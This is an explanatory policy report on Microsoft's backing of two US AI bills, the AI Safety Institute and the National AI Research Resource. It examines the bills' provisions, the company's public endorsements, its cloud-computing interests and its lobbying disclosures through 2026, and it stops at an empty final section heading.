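# Microsoft's support for the Future of AI Innovation Act and the CREATE AI Act

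## What would the two bills have done?

In 2023 and 2024 Microsoft backed two bills in the US Congress that would have written federal AI programs into law. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have done this for the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests AI systems and writes voluntary guidelines. The CREATE AI Act would have done it for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing, data and tools for researchers. Neither bill passed before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. In June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to put the institute, by then renamed, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

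### Programs that began without a statute

Both programs began without an act of Congress. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and within days the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, announced the AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) wrote in *At the Direction of President Biden* that the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to test for emerging risks.

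Bates recounts the NAIRR's longer history in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy lead a task force on the idea. The task force published its plan in January 2023 and suggested starting with a pilot. Sponsors introduced the CREATE AI Act that July. Biden's order then gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot, which opened on January 24, 2024, as Taylor (2024) reported in *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*.

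A program created under an executive order relies on powers its agency already has. A later president can withdraw the order without asking Congress, and the agency can shrink the program or merge it into something else. A program that Congress establishes by statute remains in law until Congress changes it.

Authorizing a program by statute does not fund it, though. Congress normally passes an authorization, which establishes a program or agency or permits spending on it, and then an appropriation, usually in an annual law, which provides the funds. Saturno (2023), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, traces this sequence to House and Senate rules, not to the Constitution. In the House, a member can object to money for an unauthorized program, and if the chair upholds the objection, the item is removed from the spending bill. The previous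 year's funding does not count as an authorization, and an executive order counts only if it derives from a statute. The House can waive its rule, and the Senate's is less strict.

The AI Safety Institute got its first money through that gap. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* reported up to $10 million in the fiscal 2024 spending bill, and a letter from the Federation of American Scientists (2024) confirms that Congress enacted the funding. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell had asked for it earlier that year, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). All four sponsored one or both of the bills Microsoft backed.

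Critics were still right that no law had established the institute by name. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) objected that the institute had "no authorization from Congress to receive funding or even exist." The objection goes too far on funding, because under the principle that Saturno quotes from the Comptroller General, an enacted appropriation in effect carries its own authorization.

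The CREATE AI Act, by contrast, would have authorized the NAIRR without guaranteeing funds for it. According to Senator Heinrich's fact sheet for the bill, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, the money would come "through the normal annual appropriations process," mainly to NSF, under the $1 billion a year that the 2020 act had already authorized. The U.S. Code (2020) lists $1,004,820,000 for fiscal 2024 and $1,055,060,000 for fiscal 2025, the last year included. Those sums covered a range of NSF work on AI, including faculty fellowships and education centers, so the NAIRR would have had to compete for a share.

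Congress also did not have to provide the full amount. According to the fact sheet, NSF's AI research funding was $700 million in fiscal 2023, although the 2020 act had authorized about $957 million for that year. And if Congress had passed the bill in the last weeks of 2024, NSF would have had a year to establish the NAIRR, but the final authorized year would have ended before that deadline.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act as introduced

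Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on April 18, 2024 with Young, a Republican, and two other committee members, Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn. The committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* presented it as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI through partnerships between government, business and universities.

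The institute came first. Under the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, the Commerce official who heads NIST would have had a year to establish it. Its mission was to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems, to help the government adopt AI, and to promote technical standards and innovation. In practice that meant:

- research on how to measure the safety, security, reliability and explainability of AI systems
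- benchmarks and red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail or misbehave
- an extension of NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI
- voluntary guidelines on subjects such as watermarking, privacy and the documentation of models and training data
- voluntary standards for testing models, data and the infrastructure that runs them, cloud services included

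A consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups would have supported the work, and NIST would have had to consult it at least once a quarter. NIST has special authority to hire up to 15 "critical technical experts" and set their pay. The bill would have raised that limit to 30 and extended the authority until the end of 2035. The institute's director could have accepted private gifts, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

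The second large piece was a testbed program, due to start within 180 days, that would have provided facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests. NIST would have run it with NSF, private partners and the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have supercomputers and classified facilities. The program's first priority was security. It would have looked for AI systems that could carry out cyberattacks on their own or that raised chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, could have volunteered them for testing. The R Street Institute, in *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation*, welcomed the program but wanted the federal institute to stay flexible enough to keep up with the technology. A separate testbed would have used AI and automated laboratories to find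 new materials.

The rest was mostly about research and competitiveness. The White House science office would have drawn up a list of "grand challenges," with suggested topics including chip design, ship propulsion and detecting fentanyl at the border. Within a year of that list, agencies would have had to announce at least three prize competitions or similar investments. The office would also have picked 20 datasets that private funders were unlikely to pay for, and agencies would have helped create or improve them if Congress provided the money. The administration would have sought to align AI standards through a coalition of like-minded governments, open only to countries with adequate protections for intellectual property and research security.

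None of this would have regulated AI companies. The April text has no licensing scheme, mandatory testing or penalties, and it authorizes no specific sum of money. One clause denies NIST's director any new enforcement authority, and another, in the testbed section, makes clear that nobody would have to disclose information, including trade secrets. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, described the bill's focus as "innovation, not regulation," which is a fair reading.

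The April text would not have given the institute any power to regulate AI companies, although National Review accused the companies of wanting the institute "empowered to regulate their industry." Voluntary standards can still affect who competes and how. The drafters seem to have known this, since they told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to consider such standards in a study of regulatory obstacles to AI innovation.

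### The CREATE AI Act as introduced

Senators Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Cory Booker introduced the CREATE AI Act on July 27, 2023. A release from Booker's office, which lists Microsoft among the bill's supporters, names Anna Eshoo as the lead House sponsor, joined by Michael McCaul, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte. Both groups of sponsors included Democrats and Republicans.

The *CREATE AI Act of 2023* starts from a complaint about concentration. Serious AI research needs computing power and large datasets, and access to them is "often limited to very large technology companies." The bill's answer was to have NSF establish the NAIRR within a year, with four goals: to spur innovation in safe and trustworthy AI, to improve access for researchers and students, to build up national research capacity, and to support the testing and evaluation of AI systems. The NAIRR would have offered four kinds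 of resource, all subject to the availability of appropriations:

- computing, including commercial cloud services, open source software and structured access to AI models
- data, including curated datasets and a commons where researchers could share data, code and models
- education, from training materials to technical support
- testbeds, with a catalog of open ones and help from NIST in reaching them

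Under the CREATE AI Act, US-based researchers, educators and students could have used the National AI Research Resource if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency or a federally funded research center. So could people at small businesses that had received federal funding. Staff of a large technology company would not have qualified unless the heads of NSF and the White House science office added a new category of users. The bill would also have excluded anyone working for certain foreign governments.

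NSF would have overseen the NAIRR through a program office with at least three full-time employees. An interagency steering group, chaired by the head of the White House science office, would have approved the operating plan, requested the budget and checked performance every year. A nongovernmental organization chosen by competition would have run the NAIRR day to day, and NSF could have replaced this operator if it did badly. Heinrich's fact sheet describes the operator as a university, a federally funded research center or a group of them, but the bill's wording allows other kinds of organization.

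Users would have had a free tier of access and paid for anything beyond it. The bill would have allocated a "significant percentage" of the computing to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security or trustworthiness, or on other topics in the public interest, and given those projects priority when demand exceeded supply. It did not specify the percentage, so much would have depended on the people running the program.

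### What a statute would have added

By late 2024 the AI Safety Institute was already doing much of what the Future of AI Innovation Act described. NIST (2023) had called for consortium members the day after the institute's announcement, and Stanford and Meta were among those that joined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it early access to major new models, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). In October a national security memorandum made it the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. In *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the Center for AI Policy credited the institute with quick progress but said that limited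 resources and the lack of authorization were holding it back.

The bill would have fixed the second of those problems but done little about the first. It would have given the institute a permanent mandate, more room to hire experts and a duty to report to Congress, and made the annual funding harder to challenge on procedural grounds. It would not have raised the budget. The Federation of American Scientists noted that NIST had requested another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal 2025. Appropriators would have decided on that request whether or not the bill passed.

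President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order after returning to office in January 2025. The following month, Baksh (2025), in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, reported concern about the AI Safety Institute's fate. The institute survived under another name, but a permanent mandate in statute would have made its survival less dependent on what the new administration wanted.

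The gap between the pilot and the bill was wider for the NAIRR. NSF ran the pilot with 12 other federal agencies and more than 25 outside contributors, and according to Bates it had made more than 150 resource awards. A University of Michigan team, for instance, used computing from Nvidia and Microsoft and models from OpenAI to search for energy storage materials. But the pilot depended on what its partners chose to contribute, including $20 million in cloud credits that Microsoft pledged in *Broadening AI innovation* (2024). The CREATE AI Act would have made the pilot a standing program with its own office, an operator answerable to NSF and a required range of services. Congress would still have determined the program's size each year, since full implementation, according to Heinrich's fact sheet, "depends on appropriations for FY2025 and beyond."

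## What did Microsoft say and sign, and what did it stand to gain?

Microsoft endorsed the CREATE AI Act in its own name as soon as senators introduced it. Its support for the Future of AI Innovation Act is harder to gauge because it came through letters that dozens of other organizations also signed. A Microsoft executive's statement about a specific bill commits the company more than its signature on a joint letter does. A trade association's endorsement commits it least, since the association speaks for its members as a group, and any one of them may care little about the bill.

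### The CREATE AI Act

When Senator Cory Booker's office announced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, it published a statement by Fred Humphries, Microsoft's corporate vice president for US government affairs. Humphries said the NAIRR would "increase access to computing resources and promote AI innovation and risk mitigation," and he thanked the sponsors for advancing it through the bill. This is the most direct statement Microsoft is known to have made on either bill, but it is rather mild, since Humphries did not ask Congress to pass the bill and did not mention money.

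The sponsors put Microsoft first on their list of supporters. The company was still among the nine endorsers on Heinrich's fact sheet, written after Biden's October 2023 order. Such lists are weak evidence of support, since the supporters named by Booker's office also included the National Science Foundation, which would have overseen the program, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had disbanded in 2021.

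That commission had recommended the NAIRR, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was a member. In the same release, Horvitz and other former commissioners urged Congress to "fully authorize and fund" the NAIRR. They asked for more than Humphries did, but Horvitz was speaking as a former commissioner, not for Microsoft. Six months later, when Microsoft pledged resources to the NAIRR pilot, it called advocacy for such a resource "a longstanding goal of ours" and said it had supported an earlier campaign led by universities.

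Trade associations and nonprofits did much of the later campaigning. On September 26, 2024, TechNet, an association of technology executives, led a letter asking House leaders to pass the bill before the Congress ended. None of the fourteen signatories was an individual technology company, so Microsoft took part at most through an association it belonged to.

TechNet (2024) wrote to congressional leaders again on October 31, this time alone, to endorse both the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. It also called for federal law to override state AI laws, which neither bill would have done. Anyone who treats the letter as Microsoft's position has to attribute that demand to Microsoft too.

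On November 18, 2024, Microsoft signed a coalition letter to the leaders of both chambers, urging Congress to enact the CREATE AI Act and fund it before the end of the year. The coalition of companies, nonprofits and universities argued that China's long-term investments were producing results, and repeated the bill's criticism of unequal access to computing and data. It added that passing the bill would be only one step, because the NAIRR would be of little use without reliable federal money. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, signed separately. Amazon, Google, Meta, Anthropic and about 50 universities and university systems also signed. Although Microsoft was one of many signers, it was asking for much more than Humphries had, because the letter called on Congress to pass and fund a specific bill by a deadline.

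### The AI Safety Institute

Microsoft wanted a larger role for NIST before the AI Safety Institute existed. In September 2023 Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In his testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and suggested that Congress consider directing NIST to open an office to promote it. He also proposed that federal contractors attest that they follow standards based on the framework, starting with AI systems that affect people's rights or their access to important services.

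Once the institute was running, Microsoft (2024) told NIST in formal comments that it was "keen to support its work," including through the institute's consortium. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, signed the comments. She asked for more detailed guidance on practices such as red-teaming. She also identified a scientific problem for NIST to work on, the lack of a widely recognized way for researchers to prove that a test of an AI system measures what it is supposed to. Microsoft was speaking for itself here, but about NIST's work, not legislation. It sent the comments on February 2, eleven weeks before Cantwell and Young introduced their bill. When they did, the Senate Commerce Committee published supporting quotations only from the sponsors.

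On July 29, 2024, two days before the committee voted on the bill, Microsoft signed its first letter calling for the institute to be put into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that advocates on AI policy, organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) reported more than 45 signers, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

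The signers argued mainly that good voluntary standards would help businesses use AI by making it safer to adopt. They said many companies saw the potential but held back because of the risks. Businesses outside the technology sector would benefit most, they argued, because they could not afford to design their own tests. The signers cited NIST's voluntary privacy framework, which some companies had used to stand out from competitors. They pointed out that NIST has no regulatory authority, and they expected standards written with industry to be easier for companies to adopt. They also warned that without such an institute the country risked "ceding leadership to other countries" that were already developing AI metrics and tests.

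The letter's signers asked the responsible committees in both chambers to give the institute "appropriate authorization," without citing any bill by number or title. Yet *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, by the Senate Commerce Committee majority's staff, described them as "urging passage of the Cantwell-Young Future of AI Innovation Act." The committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* repeated the claim after the vote. That description goes beyond what Microsoft signed, though it is understandable because the organizers had timed the letter for that week's session. The bill also included prize competitions, public datasets and an international coalition, on which the signers took no position.

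The second letter came closer to an endorsement. On October 21, 2024, the same two organizers wrote to the leaders of both chambers with more than 60 signers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Microsoft signed again. GitHub also signed, as did Google and Anthropic, which had not signed in July. This time the signers named two bills. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, by then numbered S. 4178, and the other was a House bill on the institute led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497).

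The signers asked the two chambers to agree on final legislation before the end of the year and to give the institute both resources and a legal basis. They wanted it to focus on research and pre-release testing of AI systems. They also now argued less from business adoption and more from foreign policy: other governments were founding their own institutes, and might write the rules if the United States did not lead. Microsoft supported the Senate bill by name, but only as one of two ways to reach the same goal. The signers would evidently have accepted a compromise that dropped much of what Cantwell and Young had proposed.

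There is no known statement by Microsoft alone supporting the Future of AI Innovation Act. Microsoft may have endorsed the bill in a separate list of supporters, which the committee linked to in its July 2024 releases but which is not readily available. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) refers to "broad industry support" in 2024. The two letters show such support for the institute, but they are weaker evidence of what any single company thought of the full bill.

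### The 2026 endorsements

Cantwell and Young reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26, 2026. The bill now uses the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Young's office released five supporting statements that day in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* included eight. None came from Microsoft or any other company. All eight were from trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups, so we can infer very little from Microsoft's absence.

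Microsoft was also missing from the list of supporters when the sponsors reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in April 2026, although both it and Anthropic had been listed in 2023. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, named seven supporters. *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, gave the same names except for TechNet. The only business on either list was Cognizant, a technology services company.

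That does not mean Microsoft opposed the 2026 bill. The sponsors may not have asked for its endorsement, or the company may have been content to leave the matter to trade associations, two of which, ITI and the Business Software Alliance, endorsed the bill. Microsoft was still publicly supporting senators' AI proposals in 2025, when it appeared on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*, which also covers the SANDBOX Act. That bill, by Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who by then chaired the committee, would let companies seek temporary waivers from federal rules in order to test AI products.

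### Cloud computing and the NAIRR

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the NAIRR. Heinrich's fact sheet calls it "a cloud computing resource." Its operator would have procured computing for researchers, and Microsoft sells computing through its cloud service, Azure.

Microsoft's contribution to the pilot was similar, since researchers would spend its $20 million in credits on Microsoft's own machines. According to Microsoft, selected projects with large workloads could use clusters of Nvidia A100 chips, and preference went to teams that could start immediately and keep the chips fully used. Smaller projects could request other machines, some with newer H100 chips. Researchers also got access to OpenAI's models through Azure and to a catalog of more than a thousand models, and they could apply to work with Microsoft's scientists.

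In August 2025, UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025), a notice to researchers at the University of Central Florida, described a further offer. Up to three large projects could each receive up to $3.5 million in Azure credits, to spend by June 15, 2026, and access to Microsoft Discovery, the company's platform of AI agents for research and development.

This helped scientists who could not otherwise have afforded the computing. The credits probably cost Microsoft less than their face value, since a cloud company prices credits at what customers would pay, not at what the computing costs to provide. They also introduced researchers to Azure, and some may keep using it once the credits run out.

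Critics had objected to this arrangement before the CREATE AI Act existed. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that the government could build the NAIRR in the near term only by licensing infrastructure from large technology companies, which would entrench the power the program was meant to offset. Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of AI Now, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*.

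Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, renewed the criticism after the pilot opened. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), she named Google, Amazon and Microsoft as the largest cloud providers and predicted that public money would end up with them. She also noted that companies often attached conditions to what they gave the pilot, such as limits on which researchers or kinds of research could use it.

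Daniel Ho and three coauthors, most of them at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, had answered the earlier version of this argument in an article in The Hill, *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* Their institute had led the call for a national resource in 2020. Ho and his coauthors argued that a few companies already dominated AI research and would dominate it further if the government did nothing. They proposed paying for commercial cloud credits in the short term while the government built its own computing facilities. They wrote that many universities had found commercial services three to eight times as expensive as running their own systems.

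The two sides disagreed less than it seems, because both expected the early money to go to commercial clouds. They disagreed about whether the government would ever build the public alternative. The CREATE AI Act would not have settled that, because although other agencies could have contributed supercomputers, the balance between public and commercial computing would have depended on the program's managers.

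The sums were small for a company of Microsoft's size. Marketplace put the cost of the full NAIRR plan at $2.6 billion. In *Winning the AI race*, his May 2025 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Smith said Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on data centers and other AI infrastructure. If Microsoft had received all $2.6 billion, the money would have covered about 3% of that year's investment. Direct revenue is therefore a weak explanation for the company's support. Whittaker's concern that the NAIRR would make these companies' infrastructure more central to national research is harder to dismiss, because scientists who learn to work on Azure could be worth more to Microsoft than the contracts.

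### Voluntary standards and binding rules

Microsoft likely stood to benefit from the AI Safety Institute because the institute's guidelines were voluntary. Microsoft had already committed to following NIST's risk framework, so guidelines built on that framework would have required few changes, while binding rules could have brought compliance costs, delays and penalties. The institute's consortium also gave companies a say in the guidelines. If standards persuaded hesitant businesses to adopt AI, as the July signers predicted, Microsoft would have had more customers.

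Smith's 2023 testimony, though, suggests that avoiding regulation was not Microsoft's only motive. He backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley under which an independent oversight body would license developers of the most capable AI models. Licensed companies might have to test models before release and notify the government ahead of large training runs. Smith also wanted licenses for operators of the data centers that run such models, which would have included Microsoft. He said the risks were too important to address "through self-regulation alone" and described NIST's framework as a foundation for legislation, not a replacement for it.

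Microsoft may still have had a commercial interest in the position it took in that testimony, because a large company can absorb the cost of a license more easily than a small competitor can. Smith acknowledged that the effect on open source models needed careful thought, and he left most of the details open. Still, in 2023 Microsoft was publicly asking for rules far stricter than anything in the Future of AI Innovation Act. Its support for Cruz's proposals two years later fits better with the view that it preferred light regulation.

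The other signers also make a purely commercial explanation less certain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, Carnegie Mellon University and the consumer group Public Knowledge signed both letters on the institute, and none of them sells cloud computing. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called authorization "the single most important AI policy" lawmakers could pass before the end of 2024. These organizations had their own reasons for wanting the institute, which is evidence that it had merits beyond its value to Microsoft but doesn't show what Microsoft's motives were. Amazon also signed both letters, and Google signed the second, so Microsoft would have shared any commercial advantage from the institute with its largest cloud rivals.

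## What do Microsoft's lobbying filings show?

Microsoft also lobbied on these subjects in private. In its reports to Congress, it listed the CREATE AI Act and the AI Safety Institute among the subjects of its lobbying, but did not name the Future of AI Innovation Act. By late 2025, neither subject had its own entry in the reports.

### What a filer has to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organization that lobbies the federal government with its own staff files a report called an LD-2 every quarter. The form that Microsoft signed on October 21, 2024, available as the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024), is typical. The filer estimates its total lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000 and chooses subject areas from a standard list. For each area it then gives:

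- the specific issues its lobbyists worked on, with bill numbers where practicable
- the houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted
- the lobbyists' names
- any interest that a foreign entity has in those issues

Microsoft must also disclose whether any of its lobbyists has a conviction for bribery, fraud or certain other crimes. But it does not have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill, how much it spent on that bill, or what its lobbyists said. A company that opposed the CREATE AI Act could have filed the same entry as Microsoft. We know Microsoft's position only from its public record, chiefly Fred Humphries' statement on the CREATE AI Act and joint letters such as the one ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) organized that October.

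The filings list lobbyists and agencies for a whole subject area, not for each bill. Microsoft put both entries under "computer industry," along with 35 other issues, and listed 11 lobbyists and 25 agencies and offices for that area, including the Postal Service. NSF, which would have overseen the NAIRR, and the Commerce Department are among the 25, but Microsoft listed the same 25 in early 2023, before either bill existed, and again in mid-2026. Humphries appears as a lobbyist in all 13 subject areas, including one that covers only funding for high-speed rail in the Pacific Northwest. These lists don't show whether he or anyone else at Microsoft ever discussed the NAIRR with NSF.

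Microsoft also leaves some outdated entries in place. In the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2023), signed that April, Microsoft still listed "U.S. Reentry in Paris Climate Agreement," two years after the country had rejoined. An entry unchanged from the previous quarter is therefore weak evidence that anyone lobbied on the issue that quarter, while a change is more informative because someone had to make it.

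### When the entries appeared and disappeared

The table compares seven of Microsoft's own reports. Four are official copies, including the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) and *Lobbying Report* (2026). The wording for late 2025 comes from unofficial copies, Congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* and *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*. The wording for early 2026 comes from Quiver Quantitative (2026), a financial data company that reproduced the list of issues.

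| Quarter | Entry for the CREATE AI Act | Entry for the AI Safety Institute or the Future of AI Innovation Act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 (signed April 20, 2023) | None | None | U.S. Senate |
| Q3 2024 (signed October 21, 2024) | "S. 2714, CREATE AI Act" | "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute" | U.S. Senate |
| Q2 2025 (signed July 21, 2025) | "HR. 2385, CREATE AI Act" | "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute" | U.S. Senate |
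| Q3 2025 | None; "AI Legislation" instead | None; "AI Legislation" instead | Congress.wiki |
| Q4 2025 | None; "AI Legislation" | None; "AI Legislation" | Congress.wiki |
| Q1 2026 | None; "AI Legislation" | None; "AI Legislation" | Quiver Quantitative |
| Q2 2026 (signed July 20, 2026) | None; "AI Legislation" | None; "AI Legislation" | U.S. Senate |

Senators introduced S. 2714 in the third quarter of 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the institute in the fourth, so Microsoft could not have listed them earlier. Its filings listed both by the third quarter of 2024. They still listed both in the following quarter, according to Legis1 (2025), a site that tracks lobbying.

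Microsoft's report for the third quarter of 2024 does not list S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, even though the bill was pending for the whole quarter and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 31. Microsoft named several other AI bills by number, including the National AI Commission Act and the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act, so it was not avoiding bill numbers in general.

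Most likely, Microsoft was lobbying for the institute and did not much mind which bill established it. Its entry closely matches the letter it signed that July, which also asked for authorization without naming a bill. The entry also mentions funding, which appropriators would have had to provide because S. 4178 authorized no specific sum. The entry is good evidence that Microsoft lobbied on the bill's central purpose, but not that it lobbied for the whole bill, because nothing in the entry relates to the other provisions.

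The AI bills on the 2024 report all lapsed when the new Congress began in January 2025. By the second quarter, Microsoft had removed four of them, including the two named above, but had replaced S. 2714 with H.R. 2385, the new House version of the CREATE AI Act. Someone at the company evidently still thought the bill worth tracking. The entry for the institute was unchanged, although the Commerce Department renamed the institute that June, so Microsoft may have kept the entry partly out of habit.

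Both entries were gone from the next report, which covered July through September 2025. Microsoft had listed "AI Legislation" in their place, just before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill on intimate images published without consent. Sources conflict on when Microsoft removed the CREATE AI Act from its filings. Legis1 described the company as still lobbying on the bill that quarter, but it is missing from the computer industry section that Congress.wiki copied, where Microsoft had previously listed it. By the first quarter of 2026, the bill was missing from all 13 subject areas.

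Microsoft removed its entries for the two bills months before senators reintroduced them in 2026, and it did not restore either entry in the quarters when the bills were reintroduced.

### Why the spending totals do not help

Quiver Quantitative (2025) put Microsoft's reported lobbying spending at $2,570,000 for the second quarter of 2025, the last quarter in its table with entries for both acts. Quiver Quantitative put the total at $2,390,000 for the first quarter of 2026, which had no entry for either act.

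No specific share of this money can be attributed to the two bills. The 2025 total covered more than 90 entries, from corporate tax and immigration to undersea cables and carbon pricing, and Microsoft did not have to divide it among them. ProPublica, whose database covers federal lobbying, warns that it can be "tricky" to work out what an organization spent on a particular engagement, because the law requires only a rounded quarterly figure. The entries may also represent very different amounts of work, from a single phone call to months on a tax bill, so dividing the total equally among them would not give a reliable estimate.

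Changes in Microsoft's total lobbying spending are weak evidence of changing interest in the two bills. Spending fell to $2.02 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, the same quarter the two entries disappeared. But it had risen again by early 2026 without either entry returning, and Microsoft had meanwhile changed other parts of its list. Comparing totals between companies is also risky, because filers can choose among three accounting methods, one based on the disclosure law and two on the tax code.

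The two bills may have been a small part of Microsoft's AI lobbying. Raw Story, a news site, found that the company had reported lobbying on at least 12 AI bills, compared with four for Google and three each for Meta and Amazon, so naming the CREATE AI Act does not show that it was a special priority. *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 63 AI lobbyists for Microsoft in 2025, second only to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with 91. Public Citizen counted lobbying as AI-related if the disclosure mentioned artificial intelligence or one of several related terms, so many of the 63 may have spent little time on AI.

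### Did outside firms work on the bills?

Microsoft named only 13 in-house lobbyists in its report for the second quarter of 2025, so most of the 63 lobbyists Public Citizen counted presumably worked for outside firms. These firms report their income from each client in their own LD-2s.

There is no sign that Microsoft hired a firm specifically to work on either bill. FifeStrategies, which ProPublica lists as earning $50,000 from Microsoft in the last quarter of 2023, reported monitoring stopgap spending bills. Its other entries from around that time include defense legislation and "issues related to cloud computing, quantum technologies, cybersecurity, and artificial intelligence." The last entry is broad enough to cover the NAIRR, but it isn't evidence that the firm ever raised the subject.

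Another firm had worked for Microsoft for well over a decade. ProPublica's *Lobbying by MICROSOFT CORPORATION* lists the bills the firm had named in its filings up to about the beginning of 2024, and the CREATE AI Act is not among them. The firm named the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which senators introduced slightly after the CREATE AI Act, so it was following AI legislation while the CREATE AI Act was pending.

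Microsoft used several other firms, and Legis1 reported that it hired three more in early 2025, including Akin Gump, which had handled AI issues for it before. One of them could have listed either bill. A filing from a firm with a short list of issues would be more informative than Microsoft's own, because the firm's fee would set an upper limit on what Microsoft paid it for that work. For example, one outside firm reported $50,000 in income from Microsoft in the first quarter of 2025, according to the U.S. Senate (2025).

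### Why did Microsoft drop the entries?

Microsoft may simply have shortened its report, since the new entry, "AI Legislation," appears where the two old ones had been. If it had only stopped lobbying on those two subjects, it could have deleted their entries without adding another, because it still had a general entry, "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition," which it had used since at least early 2023.

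In the same update, however, Microsoft made its entries for other bills more precise. It added bill numbers for the Unsubscribe Act and the SHIELD Act, and corrected the number of the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorized digital replicas of people. By mid-2026 it was listing new AI bills by number, including the AI Ready Data Act (S. 4098) and the AI Fraud Accountability Act (S. 3982). Simpler drafting could explain the change only if Microsoft simplified some of its AI entries while making others more detailed.

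Another possibility is that Microsoft had turned to broader AI bills. "AI Legislation" would be a natural description of that work, particularly if the bills were still drafts. The broader bills of 2026 came too late to account for a change Microsoft made in 2025, but Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and Microsoft publicly supported the AI framework it was part of. Microsoft did not name the SANDBOX Act in the computer industry section for the last two quarters of 2025, or anywhere in its report for early 2026. If it lobbied on the bill at all, it probably did so under "AI Legislation." It could equally have continued to lobby on the CREATE AI Act under that description.

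The remaining explanation is that the two bills had become less important to Microsoft. The institute's new name might account for the loss of one entry, but Microsoft could have updated it, and the CREATE AI Act had not changed its name. The subject also remained active. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Anthropic's lobbying included NIST in the third quarter of 2025, when Microsoft removed its entry on the institute. Microsoft did not name either bill when senators reintroduced both in 2026, even though it was naming other AI bills.

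According to Axios (2026), Microsoft's focus in the first quarter of 2026 included tax, digital trade, children's online safety and AI in education. This is only weak evidence that the two bills had become a lower priority, because Microsoft had already reported lobbying on tax, digital trade and children's safety in early 2023.

I think the most likely explanation is that the bills became a lower priority for Microsoft, though the filings cannot confirm this. The filings rule out a general move to vaguer descriptions and show no sign that Microsoft turned against either bill. They also don't prove that it stopped lobbying for them, since a company may use a general entry for a bill it cares about a great deal.

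## What became of the two bills?

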